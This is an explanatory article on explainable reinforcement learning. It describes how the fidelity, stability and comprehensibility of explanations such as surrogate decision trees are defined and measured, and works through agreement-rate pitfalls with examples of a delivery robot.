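# Explainable reinforcement learning: how the fidelity, stability and comprehensibility of explanations are defined and measured

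## What is being explained, and what the three properties mean

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of why agents trained by trial and error act as they do, and how to explain it to people. Most such agents are neural networks, and people can't work out why a robot turned left by reading a list of its network's weights. Researchers therefore build separate explanations, such as a small decision tree that imitates the agent, an image with the important pixels highlighted, a few video clips, or a sentence of text. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does or computes. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input, the training data or the random seed changes slightly. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand it. Researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure any of these properties, so a score is hard to interpret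 without knowing which definition was used.

### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. For example, a delivery robot's state might have three features (battery charge, distance to the charger, and whether it has a parcel on board), and its possible actions might be to deliver or recharge. The robot's policy is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. From here on, "the agent" means the trained policy that someone wants to explain.

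The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that earns nothing for two steps and 10 on the third has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose Q at 25% battery is 3 for delivering and 5 for recharging. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q will recharge, and the gap of 2 is the expected return it would lose by delivering at this step instead.

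So far this resembles classification, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and many explanation methods come directly from classification. The difference lies in the state distribution, which is how often each state comes up when a given policy runs. Unlike a classifier, an agent helps determine its next input through its own actions. If a robot recharges whenever its battery falls below 30%, the battery will almost never drop to 5%, but in a slightly worse copy that might happen every day. A claim that an explanation matches the agent in 95% of states therefore needs to specify which policy produced those states.

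### Kinds of explanation

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the literature by what researchers try to explain: 176 works deal with the policy as a whole, 90 with single actions and only 13 with a sequence of steps.

A surrogate policy is a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, that learns to imitate the whole agent. For the robot, it might consist of a single test that chooses recharging below 30% battery and delivering otherwise. One example is VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) explains that VIPER fits a series of trees to the agent's choices and samples the training states by how critical they are. A state's criticality is its value under the agent's policy minus the Q of the worst action there, which for the robot at 25% battery is 5 − 3 = 2. Milani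 and colleagues caution that with any surrogate, the person is still reading an approximation of the agent. Other researchers train a readable policy to do the task itself. Fidelity is then not an issue, because the readable policy is the agent. Saulières counts 54 works that take this approach and 34 that use surrogates.

An attribution explains one decision by scoring how much each input feature or pixel influenced it. When the scores are drawn over an image, the result is called a saliency map. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games. They blurred a patch of the frame, measured how much the policy's output changed, and treated a large change as a sign that the patch mattered.

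A counterfactual also concerns one decision, but it describes a change that would have led to a different one. Olson and colleagues (2021) generated game states that differ as little as possible from the current one yet lead the agent to choose a different action. The robot's counterfactual might be "at 35% battery it would have delivered".

In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward into components that mean something to a person, and Q(s, a) becomes the sum of one Q value per component. Suppose the robot is rewarded for parcels and penalized for a flat battery. Delivering might be worth 9 in parcels and −6 in battery penalties, and recharging 6 and −1. The totals are still 3 and 5, but one can now see that by recharging the robot gives up 3 in parcels to save 5 in penalties. A drawback, which Milani and colleagues point out, is that the designer has to split the reward before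 learning starts.

Other explanations pick out the decisive time steps in a longer run. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes one such method, StateMask. It trains a second network to choose when to "blind" the agent, making it act at random, while changing the final reward as little as possible. If acting at random at a given step barely affects the reward, that step was not critical.

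Summary clips are for viewers who want a general impression of the agent. HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir (2018), scores each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, then shows the agent's behaviour around the top-scoring states, checking that the clips are not all alike. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this gap is the same number that VIPER uses. Milani and colleagues observe that clips chosen this way lean toward extreme situations. The clips also do not help the viewer see how the pieces of behaviour fit together.

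Explanations can also be text. Hayes and Shah (2017) filled in templates, while Ehsan and colleagues (2018) produced free-form sentences from explanations that people had given for actions. Milani and colleagues are rightly wary of such rationalisations, because a sentence learned from human reasons may sound right for the task but have no connection to the agent's computation.

These explanations predict different things, so each needs a different test of whether it matches the agent. A tree predicts which action the agent will take. A saliency map predicts which pixels would change the action if altered, and a list of decisive steps predicts where random behaviour would reduce reward.

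### Four criteria from rule extraction

The vocabulary is older than the field. In 1988 Gallant published a routine for reading if-then rules out of a simple neural network, and a literature on rule extraction grew up around the idea in the 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle put that literature in order in 1995. Their taxonomy covers the form of the rules, how far a method looks inside the network, which networks it can handle, the quality of the rules and the cost of computing them. Under quality they listed four criteria, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, restates as follows:

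- Fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same classification.
- Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly.
- Consistency holds if rules extracted under different training sessions give the same classifications of the test examples.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule.

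*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and kept all four definitions, adding only completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover.

Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test examples correctly, each example belongs to one of two classes, and a set of rules agrees with the network on 95 of them. The rules have 95% fidelity, but their accuracy depends on where the five disagreements fall. It is 95% if the network got all five examples wrong, and 85% if it got all five right. Zhou concluded that someone who wants to understand a network should drop accuracy and keep the other three criteria, which are the three properties discussed here, apart from differences in naming.

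Zhou's wording makes consistency a yes-or-no property. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, measure it by training the network several times, extracting a tree each time, and taking the share of test examples on which all the trees agree. If three trees agree on 170 of 200 examples, consistency is 0.85. Adding a fourth training session can lower that figure or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so scores from papers with different numbers of sessions are not comparable. A more serious problem is that the score also reflects differences between the networks. If two sessions produce networks that disagree on 10% of the examples, an extraction method with perfect fidelity will reproduce that disagreement in the trees and score 0.90, even though the shortfall comes from training and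 not from the explanation.

Work in the 1995 tradition measures comprehensibility by size, without involving readers. Schaaf and colleagues calculated the average number of decision nodes on the path to a prediction, though they also inspected the trees by eye.

Two of these definitions change when applied to reinforcement learning. The correct action is rarely known, so return replaces accuracy. There is also no fixed set of test examples, because the states collected depend on which policy was acting.

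### The words in surveys of reinforcement learning

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes the fullest set of measures among the three surveys below. The table compares its terms with those of the other two. Task performance has a fourth row because all three include something under that name.

| Property | Milani and colleagues | Qing and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
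|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Fidelity: how faithful the explanation is to the model's prediction | Fidelity: how accurately the explanation portrays the agent's behaviour | Fidelity and faithfulness: how closely the explanation reflects the agent's policy or behaviour |
| Stability | No term | Robustness: whether the explanation holds up under changes and disturbances | No term |
| Comprehensibility | Comprehensibility, cognitive load, relevancy | User prediction, user confidence, descriptiveness | Interpretability and clarity |
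| Performance | The standard score for the task | The agent's cumulative reward | Whether the explanation helps to improve the agent |

Definitions of fidelity use nearly the same wording, but the measurements differ. For a readable policy that stands in for an opaque one, Qing and colleagues measure the distance between the two policies. For an explanation of single decisions, they measure how the return changes when the actions in the states marked as significant are altered. Cheng and colleagues remove the features, states or data points that the explanation identifies as critical and measure the loss in performance, where a bigger loss means higher fidelity. A paper could report "high fidelity" for either a tree that picks the same action as the agent in 95% of states or a list of time steps whose disruption reduces the return by 40%, even though the two numbers have no common unit.

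Comprehensibility has several parts. Milani and colleagues distinguish between whether a person can understand the explanation at all, how much mental effort it takes (cognitive load), and whether it offers insight to a particular audience (relevancy). User prediction, in the survey by Qing and colleagues, is close to what other researchers call simulatability, a person's ability to work out the agent's action from the state and the explanation. User confidence is different, since people can be confident in an explanation that misleads them. Descriptiveness, which Qing and colleagues themselves call informal, is hardly a measure, since it means that researchers show an example and describe why it makes sense.

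Most papers rely on it. Qing and colleagues list 21 works on self-explaining agents and the kinds of evaluation each uses. All 21 report performance and a description, but only one measures fidelity, one robustness and one user prediction. Some of this gap is justified, because a policy that was readable from the start needs no fidelity score, but that does not justify omitting tests of robustness or of how well people understand the policy.

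Stability is the property most often missing from the three surveys. Two have no term for it. The third, by Qing and colleagues, covers "robustness", which compares explanations before and after someone perturbs the state or the model's parameters. "Consistency", as Andrews, Diederich and Tickle defined it, compares explanations across separate training sessions, so a method could do well on one and badly on the other.

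Qing and colleagues found "neither standard criteria nor clear consensus" on what explainable reinforcement learning is, and no consensus on how to measure it. Four years later, Saulières still lists a unified way to compare methods as one of the field's needs, and reports that only 55 of 238 works compare their explanations with those of another method. Among the proposals are four metrics that Rosenfeld put forward in 2021: the difference in performance between the opaque model and its surrogate, the simplicity of the surrogate, the number of elements useful for the explanation, and the stability of the explainer (the method that produces the explanation). But the first metric compares only performance, so it can miss cases where the surrogate earns the same return as the opaque model by taking different actions.

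### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017 to sort evaluations by who takes part, and Saulières summarises their three levels. Functionally grounded tests need no participants, because the evaluator computes a property of the explanation, such as the number of nodes in a tree or the share of states in which the tree and the agent choose the same action. Human-grounded tests use lay people and a simplified task. For example, an evaluator could show volunteers a toy version of the delivery robot and ask what it will do next. Application-grounded tests give the explanation to people who know the real task, such as the engineers who must decide whether the robot may run in a warehouse full of staff.

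Whether the real task is the best test of an explanation depends on the property being measured. Fidelity has to be measured by comparing the explanation with the agent itself, because engineers may find a tree convincing and still be wrong about the network behind it. Much the same is true of stability. Comprehensibility is the property that depends on people. A node count is only a size proxy for it, meaning a quantity taken from the explanation in the hope that it tracks what readers can follow. Milani and colleagues insist that a study should establish whether explanations are useful and accurate, not only whether people believe they are.

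Before choosing a measure, an evaluator has to decide what kind of explanation is being evaluated, who will use it, and for what purpose. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between users without expertise, who struggle to infer the agent's strategy from highlighted pixels or a sequence of frames, and developers, who want fine detail they can use to fix a policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, Bekkemoen's review of 189 studies, connects methods to the questions different stakeholders ask, such as how to get the agent to do a particular thing.

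The same tree can be judged differently depending on its purpose. A company that plans to run the tree on the robot instead of the network cares mainly about the return the tree earns, and may even welcome a few departures from the network. An inspector who reads the tree to learn what the network will do at 5% battery needs the two to match in that state. The state is so rare that a mistake there would barely change an average over the robot's normal working day.

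## Measuring how often a surrogate policy picks the agent's action

The agreement rate is the share of tested states in which the surrogate policy and the agent choose the same action. Write π(s) for the agent's action in state s, π̂(s) for the surrogate's action, and S for a set of |S| test states. Then

agreement rate = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)],

where the sum runs over the states in S, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, call this number the fidelity score. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the same formula to 20,000 held-out state–action pairs.

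The formula doesn't specify which states belong in S or what counts as the same action. Either choice can change the score by tens of percentage points, even when the surrogate stays the same.

### Which states to test on

Suppose the delivery robot recharges whenever its battery is below 30%, and a tree that imitates it recharges only below 10%. Over 1,000 steps with the agent in control, the battery is below 30% in 20 steps and never falls as far as 10%. The tree is wrong in those 20 states, so it scores 98%. When the tree controls the robot instead, it keeps delivering as the battery runs down. It spends 250 of its 1,000 steps between 10% and 30%, where the agent would have recharged, so it scores 75%. If the evaluator tests only the 20 low-battery states from the agent's run, the tree scores 0%.

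Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, distinguishes these three measures, with B for the black-box agent and W for the white-box surrogate:

- F_B uses the states the agent visits. How well does the surrogate predict the agent in the situations the agent normally gets into?
- F_W uses the states the surrogate visits when it acts. With the surrogate in control, how often does it do what the agent would have done?
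- F_interesting uses states the evaluator selects. Does the surrogate match the agent where a lot is at stake, or where someone has a particular question?

Bewley treats F_B as the default for a person who wants to understand an agent that will stay in service, but states the agent rarely visits hardly affect this measure. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) avoided this problem by using a key-and-door task small enough to list all 16,944 reachable states and look up the agent's action in each. Checking every state this way can give one the agent almost never enters as much weight as one it enters in every episode. Most tasks have too many states to list, but an evaluator with a simulator can still set up a rarely visited state, such as a battery at 5%, and record what the agent does.

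"The states the agent visits" is ambiguous if the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution. Garrido-Merchán computes the disagreement rate (1 minus the agreement rate) twice, once on the states the agent reaches when it samples its actions and once on the states it reaches when it always takes the most likely one. Both versions discount later steps, giving each state s the weight (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s). With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps of a long episode carry 63% of the weight. A plain average over recorded states weights every step equally, so it gives a lower agreement rate if the surrogate's errors come mostly late in an episode.

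The comparison has to be between the actions the surrogate and the agent choose in the same state. Bewley criticises a 2019 study of a car-following controller for comparing the outputs of the controller and its surrogate at each point in time. If a tree sends the robot to recharge one step early, the two runs are no longer aligned in time. Their actions at step 50 may differ even if, in every later state it meets, the tree picks the action the agent would pick there.

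Test states should also come from episodes not used in training. Consecutive states are often nearly identical, so randomly splitting one pool of states puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) reports that its surrogate trees did about as well on unseen trajectories as before, and sometimes better.

### How the training procedure fixes the states

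Bewley mainly criticises researchers for training a surrogate for one of these measures and then reporting another. The three common training procedures favour different states.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to fit a surrogate. The researcher runs the agent, records each state with the action taken, and fits the surrogate to those pairs by supervised learning. This optimises F_B. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that errors can compound when the surrogate acts on its own. One mistake can take it into states that its training data never covered, where it makes more mistakes. A surrogate that errs with probability ε on the states the agent visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.1 if errors did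 not compound.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") as a remedy:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and train a first surrogate on them.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action the agent would take in each of those states, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Train a new surrogate on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.
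5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best on validation data.

The surrogate now learns from the states its own errors lead to, which is what F_W tests.

VIPER makes this loop favour critical states. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, write a state's criticality as the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected return from s under the agent's policy. In each round they draw a fresh training set from the accumulated data, with probabilities proportional to w(s), and fit a decision tree to it. The robot's state at 25% battery, with its weight of 2, turns up 20 times as often in the training set as a state where the two actions are worth 5 and 4.9. The tree then spends its limited number of branches where a wrong action could be expensive.

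The weight is only a rough measure of how much reward a mistake loses, because it is always calculated from the worst action. A state with three actions worth 5, 4.9 and −20 has a weight of 25, even if the tree's only mistake there is to confuse the first two actions, which loses 0.1. The weight also requires Q-values, which many agents do not have. For those agents, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities instead. A state then gets a high weight if the agent almost never takes one of the actions there, even if the choice of action has little effect on reward.

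Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, write all three procedures as one algorithm with two settings. A single round gives behaviour cloning, several rounds give DAgger, and switching on the weight gives Q-DAgger, the method that VIPER adapts to trees. In their experiments on classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced better surrogates than cloning, but they scored each surrogate by the return it earned when it chose the actions. Cloning may still be better for understanding the agent, because a small tree that must also fit states only a clumsy surrogate would reach has fewer branches left for the states the agent visits. Bewley similarly argues that choosing training states to improve the surrogate's own performance probably makes it a less exact replica of the agent.

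Bewley also doubts that properties proved for a VIPER tree hold for the network it imitates, because the tree learned from states it visited itself. This doubt seems right, but Bastani and colleagues prove their results for the tree, which they propose using as the controller.

If the evaluator tests a surrogate on held-out data from DAgger or VIPER, the score is neither F_B nor F_W, because the data mix states visited by the agent with states visited by every surrogate trained along the way, including the bad early ones. VIPER's resampling skews the mix further. For a DAgger-trained tree, such as the one *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses to build its explanations, the evaluator should collect new states by running the agent again for F_B and the final tree for F_W.

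### What counts as a match

Evaluators usually count a match only when the surrogate picks exactly the same action as the agent. This rule is unambiguous if the agent always takes the same action in a given state. If the agent samples its actions, the evaluator must choose whether to compare the surrogate's action with the agent's most likely action or with the one it took. Suppose that in one state the agent delivers with probability 0.7 and recharges with probability 0.3. A surrogate that always delivers in that state matches the most likely action every time but only 70% of the recorded actions, and no fixed choice can do better. A second action sampled from the agent in that state would match the first only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

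A more lenient rule counts a match if the action is among the top k. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, report both kinds of score. Their agent relieves overloaded lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations by changing how equipment is connected, and can choose from 219 actions. They trained the surrogates only on states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and for each state they stored three actions sampled from the agent's probabilities. The surrogates were a single decision tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 much larger trees.

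| Surrogate | Nodes | Matches top action | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 93.8% | 94.7% |

The forest did not outscore the small tree, even though it can represent far more complicated policies. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the sampled actions are the likely reason. The same state can appear in the training data with three different actions, and the forest may smooth over these contradictions while the small tree learns the most frequent actions. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Training both surrogates on the agent's most likely action in each state would remove the contradictions and show whether the forest catches up. The scores are also a form of F_interesting, because the data contain no calm states.

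The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks because top-k agreement gets easier as k approaches the number of actions the agent really uses, and two of the 219 actions dominate the data in this study. With only two actions, top-2 agreement is always 100%. The wording in Dmitruka and Freivalds also leaves unclear whether the score measures how often the surrogate's action is among the agent's three most likely actions or how often the agent's most likely action is among the surrogate's top three.

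If the surrogate outputs probabilities, one can compare these directly. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π̂(a|s)],

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Say the agent recharges with probability 0.51 and delivers with probability 0.49. A surrogate with 0.49 and 0.51 fails the exact-match test, yet its divergence is only 0.0008 (using natural logarithms). A surrogate with 0.99 and 0.01 passes the test with a divergence of 1.57. Exact match is the right test if the agent always takes its likeliest action, and the divergence is better if the agent samples.

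The divergence is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an action the agent sometimes takes. This happens easily with trees, since a leaf whose training examples all share one action gives zero probability to the others. Evaluators usually have to replace the zeros with a small number, and the score depends on the number they choose. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* reports cross-entropy alongside accuracy. Cross-entropy computed from the agent's probabilities equals the divergence plus the randomness of the agent's choices. Even a perfect surrogate therefore scores above zero if the agent's choices are partly random, and cross-entropies for different agents are not comparable.

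The loss used to train a surrogate can differ from the measure used to report its fidelity. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) trains its surrogate on the agent's probabilities with KL divergence, negative log-likelihood and squared error. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) combines the distance between the two policies with an estimate of how much worse the surrogate's actions are than the agent's. A surrogate trained with this combination may match the agent less often where the choice of action matters little.

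For continuous actions, such as a motor force, exact matches almost never occur. The standard measure is the mean squared error, (1/|S|) × Σ (π̂(s) − π(s))². It does not distinguish frequent small errors from rare large ones. A surrogate that is off by 0.1 in every state and one that is off by 1 in only one state out of 100 both have a mean squared error of 0.01. Reporting the largest error, or the share of states within a stated tolerance, separates the two. Correlation is a poor substitute because a surrogate that always pushed half as hard as the agent would correlate with it perfectly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a pole-balancing agent with a decision tree on the same recorded states and reports a strong monotonic correlation, though the tree can apply only a few distinct levels of force.

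### When one action dominates

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes the game Flappy Bird, in which the player has two actions, flap and do nothing. If a trained agent does nothing ten times as often as it flaps, a surrogate that never flaps agrees with the agent in 10 of every 11 states, or 91%, even though its bird would drop. A surrogate that flaps in 80% of the states where the agent flaps, and by mistake in 10% of the others, agrees with the agent less often, in 89% of states.

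| | Never flaps | Flaps, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| Agreement where the agent does nothing | 100% | 90% |
| Agreement where the agent flaps | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |

The agreement rate is higher for the surrogate that has learned nothing about flapping. Per-action agreement, in the two middle rows, shows this failure. Balanced accuracy, the equally weighted average of the per-action figures, reverses the ranking.

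Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of the surrogate's choices of a rare action are wrong. The second surrogate scores 85%, but it flaps wrongly in 1 of every 11 states and correctly in only 0.8 of every 11, so fewer than half of its flaps match the agent's. That is a serious flaw for someone reading the surrogate to learn when the agent flaps, and a full table of the agent's actions against the surrogate's would show it. Balanced accuracy is also unreliable when there are many rare actions. The power-grid agent used 149 different actions in the recorded states, and an action it took twice would count as much as one it took 2,700 times.

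The majority-action baseline is the score of a surrogate that always picks the agent's most common action. Here it is 91%, which shows that the first surrogate's score is uninformative. The second surrogate scores slightly below the baseline even though it is more informative than the first. The baseline is therefore useful for checking an agreement rate, but comparing surrogates still requires the per-action figures. If an agent takes only one action, as some in *ReShap* did, the baseline is 100% and the agreement rate is uninformative.

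Dmitruka and Freivalds give no baseline, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They report that one leaf of the decision tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always predicts the same action, a reconfiguration of one substation. If the same proportion of test states falls into that leaf, the other leaves contribute at most 10.4 points of the tree's 78.3% agreement, and this leaf contributes at least 67.9. A surrogate that always chose this leaf's action would therefore score at least about 68%, which is above the forest's 63.3% and at most about 10 points below the tree.

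*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) corrects balanced accuracy for the agent's randomness. The agent is a language model that samples its actions, while the surrogate gives one fixed answer per state. The evaluation divides the surrogate's balanced accuracy by that of a fresh draw from the agent. A ratio of 1 means that the surrogate predicts the agent's recorded actions as well as a second run of the agent would. The ratio can exceed 1 because always choosing the likelier action can beat a fresh draw, as it did in the earlier example, by 70% to 58%.

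These remedies detect the problem but don't fix the surrogate, which may require changing the training data. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) found that a robot policy trained on unbalanced demonstrations failed to learn an under-represented behaviour properly, and that reweighting the data improved it significantly. VIPER's weight can have a similar effect, but only if the rare action belongs to states where the choice of action matters a lot. Even if the training data is rebalanced, the test states should keep their natural frequencies, or the agreement rate will no longer describe the agent's normal behaviour.

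### What to report

A reader can interpret an agreement rate only if the paper also gives:

- which policy produced the test states, any filter or weighting applied to them, and whether they come from held-out episodes;
- whether the surrogate had to match the agent's likeliest action or a sampled one, and the exact rule for top-k, probability or continuous scores;
- the majority-action baseline and the agreement for each action, with the number of states behind each figure;
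- the number of episodes, and a margin of error that treats each episode as one unit.

The last item matters because states within an episode are not independent. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, 1,000 episodes produced 100,000 training pairs, or about 100 per episode. At that rate, 20,000 test pairs come from about 200 episodes. If errors cluster within episodes, the uncertainty is closer to that of 200 observations than of 20,000.

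An adequate report for the delivery robot might read: "The tree matched the agent's most likely action in 94% of 20,000 states (95% interval over episodes: 92% to 96%). The states came from 200 held-out episodes with the agent in control. A policy that always delivers would match the agent's most likely action in 88% of them. The tree matched 97% of the agent's decisions to deliver and 72% of its decisions to recharge."

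## When a surrogate agrees with the agent but performs differently

A decision tree that matches the delivery robot's network in 94% of states might deliver as many parcels as the network, far fewer, or more, because the agreement rate doesn't measure how much each mismatch affects deliveries. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the surrogate is for. Researchers in rule extraction encountered this problem before anyone applied these methods to agents.

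### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou wrote fidelity and accuracy as probabilities over a test set. Let f_N(x) be the network's answer to example x, f_R(x) the answer given by the extracted rules, and h(x) the correct answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)].

When the network gets a test example t wrong, so that f_N(t) ≠ h(t), the extracted rules lose accuracy if they repeat its answer and fidelity if they give the correct one. If the network classifies 90 of 100 examples correctly, rules with perfect fidelity are 90% accurate, and rules with perfect accuracy have 90% fidelity. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It was a practical problem because several researchers had found that their extracted rules were more accurate on new examples than the network was, and raising fidelity to 100% would have eliminated that gain.

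Zhou resolved this by separating two goals. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier is extracting rules *using* a network, which is only a tool, and should ignore fidelity. Zhou's advice to drop accuracy applies to extracting rules *for* a network, to learn how it works. In that case, rules more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they can't be showing how it behaves.

In classification, rules that agree with the network on 99% of examples have an accuracy within one percentage point of the network's, since only the remaining 1% can make a difference. The same limit doesn't apply to the gap in performance between an agent and a surrogate that acts in its place.

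### From accuracy to return

For agents, accuracy gives way to the return a surrogate earns when it is in control. Bewley distinguishes three measures that are easy to mix up:

- The mean return of the surrogate shows how well it does the task.
- The return gap is the absolute difference between the surrogate's mean return and the agent's.
- The occupancy difference compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there.

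A surrogate of a bad agent can have a high mean return and a large return gap. A surrogate can also have a return gap of zero while behaving nothing like the agent, because many policies earn the same return. The occupancy difference is the strictest of the three measures. A common version is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two occupancy distributions from their midpoint. Measured in bits, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

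Bewley notes that a surrogate with a perfect occupancy score would be identical to the agent, and so would also score perfectly on every measure of fidelity. That is true for the states the agent visits, but a perfect score implies nothing about states that neither policy enters, such as one where the robot's battery is at 5%. Small trees don't get perfect scores, and Bewley warns that lowering the occupancy difference can still reduce agreement or return.

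The link between disagreement and return has an exact form. Using the agent's own action values, and ignoring discounting, the surrogate's expected return minus the agent's is

E[Σₜ (Q(sₜ, π̂(sₜ)) − V(sₜ))],

where the sum runs over the states the surrogate visits. Each term is zero if the surrogate takes the agent's action (for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state). Otherwise it is the gain or loss from taking the surrogate's action once and then following the agent. The agreement rate counts the mismatches, while this sum adds up their costs.

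### Three worked cases

A delivery robot needs 100 steps to reach a customer and receives a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel. At step 60 it comes to a fork where one path continues to the customer and the other leads down a staircase, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. A surrogate chooses the same action as the agent in every state except the fork, where it turns towards the stairs. It agrees with the agent in 99 of the 100 steps on the agent's run, and in 59 of the 60 steps (98.3%) on its own run. However, its return is −10, compared with 10 for the agent.

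**A mirror route.** This time the robot follows a corridor for 10 steps and then goes halfway round a ring-shaped hall, which takes another 10 steps in either direction. The agent always goes clockwise and the surrogate anticlockwise. They agree everywhere in the corridor and nowhere in the ring, so agreement is 50% whether it is measured on the states the agent visits or on those the surrogate visits. Both deliver the parcel in 20 steps for a return of 10.

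| | Fatal fork | Mirror route |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the agent's states | 99% | 50% |
| Agreement on the surrogate's states | 98.3% | 50% |
| Return gap | 20 | 0 |
| Occupancy difference | 0.25 bits | 0.5 bits |

The occupancy difference is larger for the harmless detour than for the fall down the stairs. It measures how differently the two policies behave, regardless of the consequences.

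Suppose a surrogate has a 1% chance of departing from the agent at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing 200 steps without a departure is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to agree with the agent in about 99.95% of steps. If any departure makes the episode fail, a surrogate with 99% agreement fails in about 87% of episodes. If only one departure in ten does so, it fails in about 18%. These figures change if departures cluster. The same 1% could come from one episode in a hundred in which the surrogate gets every step wrong, with no departures in the other 99.

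Most disagreements between a surrogate and its agent can be harmless, as the drone trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* show. The trees agree with the networks in 97.9% of states, so if errors were independent, a drone would have only a 12% chance of matching its network throughout a 100-step episode. Even so, the safety probabilities computed from the trees, such as the chance of a collision, were within 0.6 percentage points of those the researchers measured by running the networks.

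### Agreement and return in experiments

Qian and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, since their surrogates imitate the same agent on the same states. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard test task. It was trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the agent's return, while a logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% but earned 198.4%.

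Such percentages need care because they depend on where the reward scale puts zero. If an agent earns 50 and a surrogate earns 100, the surrogate has 200% of the agent's return. If every episode also included a bonus of 100, the figure would drop to 133%, although neither policy had changed. Qian and colleagues also report −1,471% for a linear regression, which is hard to interpret except as a sign that the spacecraft crashed. Raw returns for both policies are more informative.

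In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) found a wider contrast in a less controlled comparison. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, fits a surrogate to states on the boundary between two actions. It first computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the input features, and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it then finds the state closest to halfway between their centres. Qian and Zhao's version labels each of these boundary states with the agent's action in that state and fits the surrogate to those labels.

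In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression surrogate agreed with its agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. In the chase game Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its agent in only 54.7% of states but outscored it. The two cases differ in the game, the agent's training algorithm and the type of surrogate, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. The surrogates were also trained on only one boundary point per pair of actions, which gave 36 points for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 in Road Runner. Either result may be partly luck, because there were so few examples and all came from states where the agent is supposedly close to undecided.

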